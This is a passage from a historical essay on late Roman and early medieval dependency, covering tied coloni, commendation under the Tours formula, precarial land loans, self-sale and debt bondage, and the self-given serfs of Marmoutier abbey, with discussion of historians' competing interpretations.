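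In the 380s or early 390s, the emperors extended the law tying tenants (coloni) to estates to Palestine, because their predecessors' law already held coloni "by a certain eternal right" in the other provinces. Palestine had evidently been an exception until then, but the emperors seem to have believed that the bond was normal elsewhere.

Evidence that not all coloni were tied to their estates comes from North Africa. In 1981 the Austrian scholar Johannes Divjak published newly discovered letters, most of them by Augustine, the bishop of Hippo. Letter 20*, written in 422 or 423, concerns Antoninus, a young man whom Augustine had made bishop of the small town of Fussala. Antoninus abused his position so badly that a council of bishops took the town away from him. The council left him eight nearby districts, but he demanded a ninth, an estate called Thogonoetum. The coloni there had already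 suffered from having him as a neighbour. They wrote to the woman who owned the estate that they would leave at once if she allowed him to take it over, and they asked Augustine to intervene. Both she and Augustine then wrote to the senior bishop of the province on their behalf.

If the law bound all coloni, these coloni were threatening to commit an offence by leaving, yet Augustine did not remark on it. Claude Lepelley, a historian of Roman Africa, suggested that the imperial laws had no more authority than a jurist's opinion. The ancient historian Richard Whittaker thought that nobody applied them in this case. Hoffman rejects both explanations and argues that these coloni were free to leave. He shows that Augustine was unlikely to have overlooked the law. Augustine sent a friend a copy of an imperial law against slave traders, quoted other laws to officials who were holding a farmer in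 custody, and asked a legal expert whether a landowner could turn a colonus into a slave.

Hoffman's reading is probably right, though the letter does not quite prove it. An illegal walkout would have emptied the estate just as a legal one would, and Augustine was already alarmed that people were fleeing the district. Because he sided with the tenants, he had no reason to remind anyone that they could be forced back. But the simplest explanation is that *colonus* still meant an ordinary tenant as well as a registered one, and that the people of Thogonoetum were ordinary tenants. The letter also shows that such tenants could have influence, since their landlady took up their cause.

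Hoffman's broader theory is weaker. He argues that the Latin *colonatus* meant "settlement", and that the tied coloni were people whom the government had settled on the land. His main example is a law of 409 that distributed captured members of the Sciri, a barbarian people, among landowners as coloni. But under that law, anyone who harboured these captives faced the penalty already in force for harbouring other people's registered coloni. Tied coloni therefore existed before the Sciri arrived, and the law of 332 does not mention settlers.

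The French historian Jean-Michel Carrié has gone furthest in questioning the colonate, calling it a nineteenth-century construct. That is a fair criticism of the idea that a single institution governed the whole peasantry, but it does not disprove that some tenants were bound. Constantine threatened some with chains, and Theoderic divided the children of others between two masters.

### From colonus to serf

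A western colonus of the sixth century resembled a later serf in important ways. He could not leave his estate, and he was bound from birth if either parent was bound. Sirks notes that medieval lawyers also allowed either parent to transmit servile status, and suggests that the colonate, together with the small tenant farms called *colonicae*, may have been a model for medieval serfdom. At least one large difference was the master's relation to the courts. In Theoderic's Italy, a court summoned the master when his colonus was accused of rape, so the master answered to a public authority for the people under him, whereas many lords in the year 1200 held the court themselves.

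The colonate becomes hard to trace after the sixth century. Remigius, the bishop of Reims who died around 534, left coloni to his church without mentioning the land they worked, and freed one of them, Vitalis. When Abbo, a rich landowner in Provence, made his will in 739, he listed slaves, freedmen and coloni together as the workforce of his estates. Sirks doubts that sharp legal categories still existed by then. Abbo may also have listed every kind of dependant as a formality, to leave nothing out.

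Historians cannot tell from the laws or the wills how many coloni there were or what became of their descendants. Bloch traced most serfs to coloni, freedmen and small owners, but historians would need records that follow the families of particular estates from the sixth century to the eleventh to work out the share of each. The word *colonus* is poor evidence of ancestry, because a ninth-century scribe may have used it for any tenant of the abbey who was not a slave, including one whose grandfather had owned his farm.

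## Commendation: placing one's person and land under a lord

Unlike most coloni, who were bound because a parent had been, a man who commended himself had agreed to be bound. A model of the agreement survives from eighth-century Tours. It is a formula, a template with blanks for the names, which scribes copied when somebody needed a contract. Étienne Baluze printed it in *Capitvlaria Regvm Francorvm* (1677) under a Latin heading that means "he who commends himself into another's power".

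Historians can seldom compare a formula with a real contract. Sirks points out in *Dependencies in the Formulae in the Frankish Kingdom* (2025) that the archives mostly kept charters about land ownership, which mattered to churches long after the people concerned had died. The Tours text therefore shows what a scribe expected a man commending himself to agree to, but not how many men did so.

### The terms of the Tours formula

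In the English translation in the Ames Foundation's *Documents of Continental Feudalism*, the man tells his "great lord" that, as everyone knows, he cannot feed or clothe himself, and so he has asked to come under the lord's protection. The plea may be partly conventional. In a Spanish translation, Universitat de València's *Fórmula de encomendación I*, he appeals to the lord's piety, and a scribe could have used the same humble opening for somebody who was merely short of money. But the man names no enemy and mentions only his lack of food and clothing, which supports what Bloch wrote about food as a motive.

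The lord must supply food and clothing, but only "as far as I shall merit by my services". The formula sets no ration and leaves open who decides what the man deserves, so the lord probably decided. A man who fell ill or grew too old to work would have had little to rely on except the lord's conscience and his neighbours' opinion.

In return, the man owes whatever services are "becoming to a freeman". The formula does not specify the tasks or the number of days. The phrase presumably ruled out treating him as a slave, but local opinion must have settled whether a lord could order a free man to clean the stables. It did not guarantee gentle treatment, since Constantine had used much the same words about the coloni whom he threatened with chains.

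The man stays free, however, and in commending himself he uses one of a free person's powers. Sirks discusses a formula from Sens for freeing a slave. It lists what the freed person may now do, including choosing a protector from among churches or respectable men. People who gave up their free status used another kind of document, the self-sale, which Rio has studied.

But once the man from Tours has chosen a lord, he must remain under that lord's power all his life and will "never have the right to withdraw" from it. He loses the freedom to go elsewhere while his legal status stays the same, so it is hard to say how free such people were. A court would have treated him as a free man but might still have sent him back to his lord.

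If either man tries to break the agreement, he must pay the other a sum of money, and the agreement still holds. The clause applied equally to both, but the lord could afford the fine and a man who could not buy his own food could not. It threatened the poor man with debt, and in formulas from Angers people who could not pay their debts handed themselves over to their creditors. Because payment did not end the agreement, neither could buy his way out, and a lord who tired of feeding his man remained bound to him, at least in theory.

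Finally, the man and the lord have the agreement written out twice and confirm both copies. The man's copy was worth having because it recorded that he had entered the lord's service as a free person. Other formulas Sirks describes allowed people to replace documents lost to fire, burglary or shipwreck, so owners evidently thought such papers worth replacing. Many who commended themselves probably could not read, but they could have understood the text when somebody read it aloud.

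In the formula, the man promises his own service for life but does not bind his children. The scribe could easily have added his descendants if the lord had wanted them. Monks at Marmoutier, an abbey just outside Tours, included descendants in a later charter that Salmon printed in *Le livre des serfs de Marmoutier* (1864). In it, a man named Geoffrey and his mother, Orguen, gave themselves and all their future offspring to the abbey as serfs.

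The Tours formula also leaves open what happens when the lord dies. His son might want to keep the man, and the man might have nowhere better to go. The question never arose if the lord was a church. Stefan Esders has shown how much this mattered for freed slaves, over whom churches often held a patron's rights. Churches regarded those rights as property they could not give away, so the tie became permanent and passed to the freed slaves' descendants. Free people who commended themselves were in a different legal position, but those who chose an abbey also had a lord that would outlive them and their children.

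### Kings, soldiers and beggars

Better-off men commended themselves as well as the poor. In the seventh century a man could come to the Frankish king's palace with his weapons, swear loyalty with his hands in the king's, and join the royal bodyguard. According to the model document for such an appointment, anyone who killed him would owe 600 solidi. This service raised his standing, whereas the man in the Tours formula seems to have gained little except his keep.

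Even kings commended themselves. In 826 the exiled Danish king Harald Klak placed his joined hands between those of the emperor Louis the Pious and handed over himself and his kingdom. Oliver Salten (2014), in *Überlegungen zur gesellschaftlichen Relevanz vasallitischer Beziehungen in der Karolingerzeit*, compares him with several Viking leaders who commended themselves to Louis's son Charles the Bald. Weland did so in 862, shortly after Charles had captured his son, and others did so in 873, while Charles was besieging them in Angers. Salten concludes that commendation was a gesture of submission and that these men made it because they were in trouble. Like people who commended themselves because of hunger, they were bargaining from a weak position.

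The armed followers of a lord were his vassals. The word comes from a Celtic term for a servant, and Salten finds no mention of freeborn vassals before the early eighth century. He counted about 1,060 charters from ninth-century Bavaria, and only 16 use the word. Yet one court document from Freising, dated 822, names 56 vassals. Salten suggests that vassals left their position out of the charters for their own gifts and exchanges because it still seemed lowly. That may be right, but a man giving a field to a bishop also had no particular reason to mention his lord.

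Most historians have stopped picturing Carolingian society as organised from top to bottom by ties between lords and vassals since Susan Reynolds attacked that view in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994), but they have not agreed on a replacement. West explains in *Lordship in ninth-century Francia* that they still dispute whether lordship already pervaded the Frankish kingdoms in the ninth century or became dominant only later. If it became dominant only later, the Tours formula describes one option among several for a poor man of the eighth century, and many of his neighbours could have managed without it.

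### Leaving a lord and choosing another

The Tours formula gives no grounds on which the man may leave his lord, but Frankish rulers recognised some in their capitularies (royal ordinances). One rule, from between 805 and 829, forbade a man to leave his lord after receiving the value of a solidus from him, unless the lord tried to kill him, beat him with a club, violated his wife or daughter, or tried to take his inherited property. An ordinance of 743 had equated a solidus with twelve pence, so a lord who had fed a man through the winter had presumably spent enough to stop him leaving.

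In 816 Louis the Pious issued a similar list, which Fordham's *"Feudal" Capitularies* reproduces in English. A man could leave if he proved that his lord had done any of the following:

- tried to reduce him unjustly to servitude
- plotted against his life
- committed adultery with his wife
- deliberately attacked him with a drawn sword
- failed to defend him when able to do so.

The ground about servitude suggests that Louis knew of lords who treated commended men as unfree and considered this an abuse. Only the last ground concerns the protection the lord had promised. Neither list includes failure to provide food, although food was the first thing the man in the Tours formula asked for. If his lord let him go hungry, he could perhaps claim the money penalty, but he had no clear right to leave.

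Louis's list may not have helped a poor cultivator much. The translation uses the word "vassals", and a man whose lord drew a sword on him probably had a sword too. The rule about clubs seems closer to farm life. In either case the man needed proof, and another capitulary of the period barred landless free men who lived on a lord's estate from testifying. They could still support another free man's oath by swearing alongside him. If courts applied this rule to every kind of dispute, many of the people most likely to have seen a lord beat his man could not testify about it.

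The best-known Frankish statement about choosing a lord dates from 847, when the three surviving sons of Louis the Pious, who by then ruled separate kingdoms, met at Meerssen, near Maastricht. They declared that each free man in their kingdom "shall choose a lord", whomever he wished, from among the kings and their followers. They may have been ordering free men to find a lord or promising that they could pick their own. A promise is somewhat likelier, because the brothers named no penalty for having no lord.

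Whichever they meant, they did not give the free choice to a man who already had a lord. He could not leave without just cause, and nobody else was to receive him except as custom had allowed under earlier kings. This resembles the imperial laws against taking in another landowner's coloni. The Meerssen rule was probably weaker because it set no fine, but it hindered a discontented man in the same way.

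The kings at Meerssen seem to have been concerned mainly with the army. Each king's men had to follow him to war whichever kingdom they lived in, and only a major invasion required everyone to fight together. A ruler who relied on lords to bring their men on campaign had an obvious interest in keeping those men with their lords.

### Giving land and borrowing it back

The man in the Tours formula apparently had no land to offer. In a formula from Visigothic Spain, which Universitat de València prints beside the one from Tours, a man in a similar position asks for land. He says that he has run from place to place looking for food without success. The lord lends him fields to cultivate, and he promises to cause no trouble, to be always ready to serve and defend the lord, and to pay a tenth of the crop each year, as coloni did. He remains free, but his obligations are already much like those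 of a bound tenant.

A *precaria* was a loan of land made on request. Landowners used it far more often than beggars did. Typically, the owner gave his land to a church and received it back to use for life. Brigitte Kasten, in *Precarial Contracts Between Members of Different Social Groups* (2025), traces the arrangement to the Roman *precarium*, a free loan of an item such as a horse or a book, which the lender could recall at any time. In the late Roman West, large landowners began to lend land in this way, initially for five years. Some coloni who had their own farms kept cultivating them as leaseholders under the landowner's protection, and so avoided tax. The precaria therefore grew partly out of the patronage that Salvian attacked.

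Frankish scribes kept model documents for both parties. One in the Ames Foundation collection, from the first half of the seventh century, is a letter from a husband and wife to a bishop. They have given his church an entire estate and will keep the use of it as long as either of them lives, but they may not sell any of it or reduce its value. They must renew the letter every five years, presumably so that the church's ownership is not forgotten. The donors in these models were clearly not desperate. In a companion document, a couple gives away several estates, with vineyards, tenants and slaves.

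The Tours collection that contains the commendation formula also includes a model for the lender's reply. In Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt's *Tours 38 (deu)* (2023), a German translation, an abbot lends church land to a man who has pledged his own property in return. The man will hold both for life but may not sell or give away either. Each year, on the saint's feast day, he will pay some silver for the church's lamps. If he is late, he must promise payment, but he does not lose the land. The commendation formula has no such protection for the man who commends himself for food. He had nothing to exchange, and the scribe left his lord's obligations vague.

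Kasten estimates that about 1,500 records of such loans survive from the eighth and ninth centuries, several hundred of them as originals, especially from the abbey of St Gall in what is now Switzerland. Many contain terms tailored to one person. In 863 an ageing landowner named Wolfker made an agreement with St Gall that allowed him either to move into the monastery, which would provide comfortable lodging, food and clothing, or to stay at home. If he stayed and his son looked after him properly, the son could keep the holding and pay the abbey rent. If the son neglected him, the land would go to the abbey when Wolfker died.

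Wolfker was using the abbey as insurance against his own son, and perhaps as a threat. He too wanted food and clothing, but his land let him choose between two possible providers. A richer man, Cozpert, got even better terms in 816. In return for his gift, St Gall promised him eight solidi a year in coin, cloth or cattle, as well as two serfs, a mounted servant and a packhorse for journeys to the royal court or Italy. If he ever moved in, he would have his own heated room and new clothes every year, including six shoes and a cap.

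Women made similar contracts. Four who dealt with St Gall arranged to receive grain, good piglets and clothing every year while continuing to live at home. Kasten thinks they may have feared a bad harvest, which an abbey with land in many places could survive more easily than a single estate. None of the four gave up her freedom for this protection. Some of the widows who later made such contracts with abbeys in Lorraine became poor anyway.

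### Whether lender and holder were equals

Kasten takes her figures on who held these loans from Katharina Groß, who examined 177 grants by churches and monasteries in Lorraine in the tenth and eleventh centuries.

| Holder of the loan | Share |
|---|---|
| Secular nobles | 41% |
| Clergy, monks and nuns of noble rank | 19% |
| Free peasants | 24% |
| Estate officials and servants | 7% |
| Soldiers | 5% |
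| Vassals and other sworn followers | 3% |
| Unfree people | 1% |

Nobles held 60 per cent of the loans, and Kasten suspects their share was even higher in the ninth century. Free peasants held about 42 of the 177 loans, which shows that they could make such contracts but not that many of them did.

These figures count against a simple account in which a precaria was the first step towards serfdom, since most of the holders on record were in no danger of becoming serfs. But the records are a poor sample of what happened to small farmers. Laymen also lent land to one another by precaria, and none of their contracts survives from the period. A peasant who surrendered his farm to a local strongman would not appear in an abbey's archive, and he may never have had a written agreement. Kasten herself suggests that unequal contracts are rare in the early records partly because the profits were so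 uneven.

Charlemagne and Louis the Pious thought that small owners were under pressure. Their capitularies forbade powerful men to make poor free men sell or give up their property, and recorded complaints that bishops, abbots and counts were taking it. According to *Were Carolingian Free Men Getting Poorer* (2026), many scholars have concluded that great landowners were driving small and middling owners into tenancy. Such owners supplied most of the men in the Frankish armies, so kings had a practical reason to protect them. The complaints show that some poor men did not regard these transfers as voluntary, though they do not show how common the abuse was.

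Scholars also disagree about whether the contract made the holder subordinate to the lender. Stefano Pivano, who studied Italian farm contracts in 1904, thought it did. He argued that the land went back to the lender without the holder's consent, and that the two sides' documents did not have to match. Groß disagreed in 2014. In Lorraine, scribes often wrote the contract twice on one sheet and cut the sheet in two, giving each party half. She argues that this let a great abbey and a humble holder negotiate as legal equals, and that the ceremony of cutting had this effect even if the two texts differed.

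Pivano's point about consent is weak. The holder had agreed at the outset when the loan would end, and having to leave when a lease runs out does not make a tenant his landlord's subject. Groß is probably right that the parties were equal in the sense that either could hold the other to the written terms, but the bargain itself could still be very unequal. The Tours commendation formula also provides for two copies and sets the same penalty for both parties, though one of them cannot feed himself.

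Kasten sides mostly with Groß. She cites the historian Ian Wood, who emphasised that the holder joined a church's circle of patronage and that both sides then had claims on each other. This is convincing for people like Wolfker and Cozpert. But she accepts that the parties could be very unequal, and that the contract did not always benefit the church. Between 1060 and 1075 Abbot Grimold of Saint-Vanne, in Lorraine, leased some of his monastery's land to a follower of his superior and political enemy, the bishop of Verdun. Grimold noted in the contract that he had acted against his will.

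### What the heirs lost

The person who made a precaria usually kept the use of the land for life, so most of the loss fell on the heirs. Under the seventh-century model, the church took over the estate as soon as both husband and wife were dead, without needing a court judgment or the heirs' consent. It also received every improvement the couple had made, so a son who had helped his father clear a wood or plant a vineyard got nothing for his work. Sirks thinks churches valued written documents partly because they expected heirs to dispute such gifts.

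Parents with enough to offer could try to arrange in advance for their children to keep the land. One couple gave several properties to the church of St Martin at Tours and asked to hold them on loan, along with some of the church's own land. They also asked that their sons Gerbald, whom they intended for the clergy, and Isaac hold everything after them. Mabille printed the charter in *La Pancarte Noire de Saint-Martin de Tours*. Wolfker's son could also stay on the land if he behaved well, but he would have to pay rent for a holding that his father had owned outright.

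The same clause affected rich and poor families differently. A nobleman who gave away one estate usually had others to leave to his children, while a peasant who gave away his only farm left his children free but landless. To keep farming it, they had to ask the church for a new loan, and unlike their father, they had no land to offer in exchange. They would also have fallen under the rule that kept landless men on a lord's estate from testifying. Where custom let the son take over the holding, as Bloch thought it usually did, the family at least escaped eviction.

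The land loan probably did more than the personal commendation to pass dependence on to the next generation. The man in the Tours formula promised only his own service, and his children could in principle go where they liked. The children of a small owner who had given his land to a lord might have had to accept the lord's terms without having promised anything, because the lord now owned the fields they lived on.

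However, the written terms did not always decide who kept the land. From the 740s Frankish rulers made churches lend estates to the rulers' soldiers and followers. The ordinance of 743 set the rent at twelve pence a year for each estate and promised that the land would return to the church when the holder died, unless the ruler needed to renew the loan. Kasten compares these grants to forced loans to a modern state, because the churches could not refuse. In the ninth century some churches went to court with what they believed was proof of ownership. By then the holders' families had possessed the land for three or four generations and still served the king. He could not remove them without starting new conflicts, so the churches had to settle for double rent.

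## Selling one's own freedom

The man in the Tours commendation formula remained legally free, but the same collection also contains a model document for a man selling his freedom, which Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt's *Tours 10 (deu)* (2023) gives in German. The man tells the buyer that he has decided to give up his freeborn status and enter servitude. He has received a price that suited him, and from that day the buyer may do whatever he likes with him, as with his other unfree people. Anyone who contests the sale must pay a pound of gold and five pounds of silver.

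Historians call this a self-sale. French scholars use the term *autodédition*, or self-giving, when a person gave himself, usually to a church, without taking a price. The scribe at Tours left the price blank and gave no motive. Formally, the seller kept the money, but a master with full power over a man presumably controlled his money too. The price was therefore most useful to someone who already owed it to a third party or had relatives to feed.

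### Roman disapproval and Frankish tolerance

Roman jurists held that a free man had no price, and they treated self-sale as a kind of fraud. In the case they discussed, a free man let an accomplice sell him as a slave and took a share of the money. As Rio explains, he could recover his freedom if he had been under twenty, if he had not known that he was free, or if the buyer had known that he was free. Otherwise he remained the buyer's slave as a punishment.

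In a village, the buyer must usually have known that his neighbour was free, so the last exception could have invalidated most self-sales. Courts seem to have avoided this by asking whether the man had taken a share of the price, since no real slave would have received one. Lawmakers therefore allowed self-sale in effect, although they denounced it.

Emperors sometimes annulled these agreements. In the third century Valerian and Gallienus answered a man who had been forced to sign a statement that he was a slave. They told him the document would have been worthless even if he had signed it willingly, because a private agreement could not make anyone a slave. Rio thinks emperors objected more to the agreements being private than to the loss of freedom, since the same rulings often cancelled informal grants of freedom to slaves. A person's status affected his taxes, and when a man sold himself,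 his new master took over his tax liability. Many of the rulings come from Diocletian, whose tax system depended on an orderly record of who was free.

Only one emperor seems to have tried seriously to end the practice. In the late ninth century Leo VI, who ruled in Constantinople, ordered that both buyer and seller be flogged and that the seller remain free. He also admitted that people were selling themselves all the time, and Rio doubts that his law stopped them.

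Western kings no longer ran the Roman tax system and had less reason to interfere in self-sales. The Visigothic code still condemned the seller: "he who submitted to slavery willingly does not deserve to be free". But in the late seventh century King Ervig allowed him or his family to undo the sale by repaying the whole price. The man then became fully free again, whereas a slave freed under Roman law became a freedman. In a model document for a self-sale, a Visigothic scribe had the seller acknowledge that the law forbade people to lower their own status, but then claim the power "either to better or depress his status as he judges fit".

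Under Bavarian law, a poor man could keep his freedom and his inheritance unless he chose to hand them over. Frankish kings mostly took self-sale for granted and dealt with the disputes it caused. Pippin III, Charlemagne's father, ruled that a woman could normally have her marriage annulled if her husband became unfree, but not if he had sold himself during a famine, because she had benefited from the sale. Charlemagne cancelled self-sale documents in Italy, in 776 or 781, but did not try to do so in Francia. The historian Rosamond McKitterick sees the Italian measure as a way to win over people he had recently conquered.

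### Half a man's freedom for a loan

A man who needed silver could sometimes pledge part of his freedom instead of giving up all of it. In the model bond *Angers 38 (deu)* (Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt, 2023), a borrower acknowledges a loan of an unspecified number of ounces and pledges half of his status. On a fixed number of days each week, he must do any permitted work the lender gives him. After an agreed number of years, he repays the silver and gets his bond back. If he neglects the work or the payment, he owes double. Sirks writes of three days a week, but the scribe left the number of days blank.

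Borrowers who pledged their labour worked in place of paying interest, according to *Darlehen und Schuldscheine im Frankenreich (6. bis 9. Jahrhundert)* (Lößlein and Walther 2022), a study of the ten Frankish promissory notes that survive as models. The work did not reduce the debt, so a borrower could work for the lender for five years and still owe the full loan. The only note that charges interest in money sets the rate at a third of the loan each year, when Roman law usually allowed at most 12.5 per cent. Borrowers with a field or a vineyard could pledge the harvest instead, so those who pledged their labour probably had little else to offer.

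The terms of work varied too. At Angers the word "permitted" probably excluded tasks considered fit only for slaves. In a note from the seventh-century collection of Marculf, the borrower also works on set days, but he allows the lender to beat him like the lender's other servants if he is slow or careless. Protection from beating was one of the privileges that distinguished free people from the unfree, and this borrower gave it up without selling his freedom.

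Regular labour for somebody else was also risky because courts could treat it as a sign that a person was unfree. In another Angers model, a man who denies that he owes service has to swear before twelve men that he has lived as a free man and done no such service for at least thirty years. A borrower who had spent years working for his lender could not honestly have sworn that.

Two models from Sens, dating from Charlemagne's time, begin with a free man threatened by famine. In Sens 3 the man borrows silver and promises to do any reasonable work on certain days each week, but the work is never called unfree. In Sens 4 the man gives up his freedom completely, and his creditor may sell, exchange or punish him like his other slaves. Rio uses the pair to argue that scribes wrote "poverty" and "famine" for people in very different positions, and that what became of them depended on how well they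 could bargain.

The two men may not have started in the same position, however. The man in Sens 4 had already taken a loan and could not repay it. He could have signed a bond like Sens 3 a few years earlier, and a scribe who kept the models side by side may have expected some clients to need both. If so, the two cases differ partly in timing. Rio has a better comparison from the Visigothic collection, where two poor men have only their labour to offer. One sells himself, while the other, the wanderer who asked a lord for fields, becomes a tenant and stays free.

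### Debtors or slaves

Sirks thinks "self-sale" is the wrong name for many of these agreements. He prefers "submission", a translation of *obnoxiatio*, the heading of Sens 4. In late Roman administrative law, a person who was *obnoxius* for a public duty had to obey the authorities in that matter but stayed free. On his reading, the Frankish debtor came under another man's power much as a colonus did, without becoming a slave. He compares Angers 38 to *paramonē*, the Egyptian labour contract that he also sees as the origin of the colonate.

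His best evidence is the release document, or *vacuaturia*. Normally a debtor who repaid his loan took back his bond. If the creditor could not find it, somebody might produce it later and claim the debtor. In Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt's *Angers 18 (lat)* (2023), a creditor therefore confirms that he has his silver back and declares the missing bond void wherever it may turn up. Another Angers model does the same for a lost deed in which someone had transferred his entire status. Sirks points out that under classical Roman law a man who had lost his freedom could not regain it merely by recovering a document.

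This is convincing for Angers 38, in which the borrower keeps half his status and expects to recover the rest, but harder to accept for Sens 4. Sirks wonders whether creditors could really sell such people or whether scribes were only stressing how much power creditors had, but nothing in the text limits that power, and Lößlein and Walther consider this man's loss of freedom complete. The possibility of release also does not prove that the condition was not slavery. King Ervig let self-sellers buy themselves back, and the code he was revising plainly called their condition slavery. The releases may instead show that slavery had become easier to leave, at least for people who had entered it by contract and could find the money, though the two interpretations differ little for a debtor who never found it.

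### How much choice the sellers had

Rio argues that people gave up their freedom in many situations, not only when they were close to starving. A couple in another Angers model handed over themselves along with their house, land and vineyard. Unlike other sellers in the collection, they did not agree that the buyer could treat them like the rest of his slaves. In 788 a man gave himself to the Italian abbey of Farfa to work as its miller. He kept half of the mill's revenue and the right to choose who would inherit his property. Ubaldinus, who gave himself to Farfa in 772, was to receive clothes and shoes as the monks did, but would owe twenty solidi if he ever tried to leave. At Lucca two men gave themselves and their property to a church and afterwards owed it only one solidus a year.

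Also at Lucca, in 771, a man meant to give a church his property, but the scribe mistakenly wrote that the man was giving himself as well. The scribe had to write a new charter and explain the error on the back. Rio infers that people did not see adding oneself to a gift of land as especially drastic. She may be right, but someone thought the difference important enough to have the charter replaced.

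Vlassopoulos, in *Recent books on ancient slavery, II*, summarises Rio's later book as showing that early medieval people could trade their status like a commodity, but that those with little to offer ended up in much the same condition as ordinary slaves. The man in Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt's *Angers 3 (lat)* (2023) had almost nothing to offer. He had suffered torture for theft and was in danger of death when another man paid for him. In return he sold his rescuer his entire status and all his belongings. In Formulae-Litterae-Chartae Projekt's *Marculf II,28 (deu)* (2023), a condemned man whose rescuer also paid for him swears never to leave the rescuer's service. If he tries to leave or looks for another lord, his master may punish him as he likes or sell him.

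According to the notes to this translation, Frankish law set payments for offences so high that most offenders could meet them only if others contributed. The thieves who sold themselves were presumably those whose relatives could not or would not help. Scribes still described these sales as voluntary, as in Angers 2, where a thief who cannot compensate his victims submits to them. Historians can therefore infer very little from the word about how much choice a seller had.

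References to poverty are not much more reliable. Dominique Barthélemy, a French historian who studies the eleventh century, suggests that scribes mentioned need because relatives might otherwise contest the loss of a family member or his land. The terms of an agreement are therefore better evidence of a person's position than the reasons the scribe gave. If a miller kept half the takings, for example, he had something the abbey wanted.

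The evidence that famine drove people to sell themselves is firmer. Gregory, bishop of Tours, reported that poor people did so in the famine of 585. Rio warns that Gregory placed the episode among murders, rebellions and strange portents, as a sign that the kingdom was in disorder. But this objection doesn't apply to Pippin's ruling about wives, since he would hardly have legislated about famine sales if nobody had brought him such a case. In a Durham document of about 1050, an Englishwoman frees people "whose heads she took in exchange for food in those evil days".

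Debt is more disputed. Rio thinks many borrowers could not repay and some may never have intended to, because a man could more easily negotiate limits on his work if he called his self-sale a short loan. Lößlein and Walther object that Sens 4 is the only model in which a borrower becomes unfree because he cannot repay a loan. They also ask why anyone would lend to a man certain to default instead of buying him immediately. They think most borrowers were small farmers who worked for the lender while their families kept the farm going, much as an abbey's unfree tenants farmed their own plots and also worked on the abbey's land.

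A lender might well have preferred a loan, though. He got labour every week until he was repaid, which left the borrower fewer days to earn the silver, and at Angers he could claim double if the borrower defaulted. But the collections of Angers, Marculf, Tours and Sens all include releases for lost bonds, which scribes would hardly have kept if borrowers never repaid. Some people clearly got out of debt, but model documents cannot show how many.

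### Ways back to freedom

In 864 the Frankish king Charles the Bald tried to protect people who sold themselves because of hunger. In the Edict of Pîtres he encouraged those who could afford it to buy the hungry as an act of charity. People who sold themselves could buy back their freedom on favourable terms, and nobody was to sell them abroad. Charles found little guidance in Frankish law, so he relied on a Roman rule about the sale of children and on a passage in Leviticus. Under the biblical rule, an Israelite who had sold himself went free with his children in the jubilee year.

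Charles expected buyers to object to the right of redemption. A man who might buy back his freedom after the next good harvest was worth less than one the buyer could keep for life, so rich men had a reason not to buy. Charles answered anyone who refused to pay for a free man "if he is not going to keep him as a slave forever" with a verse from the First Letter of John about a rich man who sees his brother in need and feels no compassion. He threatened them with the loss of God's love but apparently not with a fine. The edict also did little for a seller who could never save enough to buy his release.

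A Lombard law of 755 dealt with people who had entered service without being sold. Normally a person who had served for thirty years could no longer claim to be free. King Aistulf made an exception for anyone who had served an official or another man out of goodness, provided that all his relatives were clearly free. He reasoned that it was against God's command for such a man alone to lose his freedom merely for having served a long time. People whom a court had handed over for theft or another crime had to keep serving.

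The exception probably helped the first generation most. A volunteer could point to free parents and brothers, but a son who had grown up in the lord's service could less easily show that all his relatives were free, since his father had served the same lord. The law also covered only those who had given their service. Lombard lawmakers did not mention people who had sold themselves, and a lord who had paid for someone would have had a stronger claim than one who had only received thirty years of help.

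### The serfs of Marmoutier

The largest collection of self-givings comes from the abbey of Marmoutier. Around 1070 its monks gathered more than a hundred documents about their unfree dependants into a volume, the Book of Serfs, and later added others. The book contains sixty-five cases of people who gave themselves to the abbey. Historians who believe that society changed abruptly around the year 1000 have cited these cases as evidence that large numbers of peasants were losing their freedom. Rio thinks that people had been making such agreements all along and that the monks had started to keep better records, perhaps because the abbey's lands had suddenly grown.

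Barthélemy reconstructed the circumstances behind some of the cases and found people who were far from desperate. Many, he argues, were skilled workers or men who ran the abbey's affairs, and they bargained hard before becoming serfs to advance their careers. Two documents that Ó Súilleabháin translates in *The Liber de Servis of Marmoutier* fit this description fairly well. Bertran Agnellus, his wife Ermentrude and their son Rigald became serfs, and in exchange the monks allowed Bertran to buy a house in their town. The seller, Hademar, was one of the abbey's serfs, so the monks were probably making sure that the house stayed with their own people.

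The second man, Hildgod, was a freeborn servant in the monks' household. He declared that he feared God and had nothing more valuable to offer than himself. He then hung a rope around his neck, took four pennies from his head and placed them on the altar. Since he already worked for the monks, he may have wanted a permanent place with them. The witnesses included a miller, a tailor and a cellarer, the kind of people Barthélemy has in mind. The scribe did not record which of them were serfs.

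The four pennies were the yearly head payment, or chevage, and cannot have been what the abbey mainly wanted. Another document records that the monks paid twelve solidi, or 144 pennies, for an unfree woman named Gerlenda, which would have taken thirty-six years of head payments to recover. The monks specified that she and any children she had were to serve the poor in the almshouse or anywhere else the monks sent them. Her case shows that Marmoutier bought people as well as recruiting them, but it does not refute Barthélemy, because she had not given herself to anybody.

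### What the children inherited

In no. 27 of the Book of Serfs, which Salmon printed in Latin, a man named Tetbald gives himself to the abbey with his wife Guitburgis and their sons Rainald and Hermemar. They act of their own accord, for the love of God, and each places four pennies on his or her head. They also commit all their present and future offspring to serve the abbot and monks as serfs for life. The monk who managed the abbey's property in their village arranged the gift. He may have been helping a family that wanted the abbey's protection or putting pressure on one that already depended on him. The document does not mention anything the family received.

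Carolingian rulers had been more careful about the families of people who gave up their freedom. A ruling of 819 confirmed that when a man voluntarily became unfree, his existing children stayed free. Another, of 822 or 823, let his wife keep her freedom too, although any woman he married later would lose hers. Tetbald's two sons at least took part in the ceremony, even if they were too young to understand it, but his later children had no part in it.

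Some people managed to protect the next generation. In models from Angers and Sens, a master promises that a free woman who marries his slave will remain free, and so will her children. The Englishwoman in the Durham document freed the children of her famine dependants, "born and unborn", and Rio suggests that this may have been part of the original understanding. Rio also recognises that children were in a weaker position than their parents because they were already unfree. A free man who disliked an abbey's terms could try another lord, but if he accepted them, his son had to negotiate with the abbey that owned him.

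Paul Fouracre, who studied the disputes at Marmoutier, accepts that entering serfdom could help a person's career but finds that later generations might regard it as a disability, and that the disadvantages could outweigh whatever the first serf had gained. This seems right, and it is compatible with Barthélemy's view of the people who made the bargains. Bertran got his house, and his son may have inherited it, but more distant descendants would have been serfs even if the family had lost the house.

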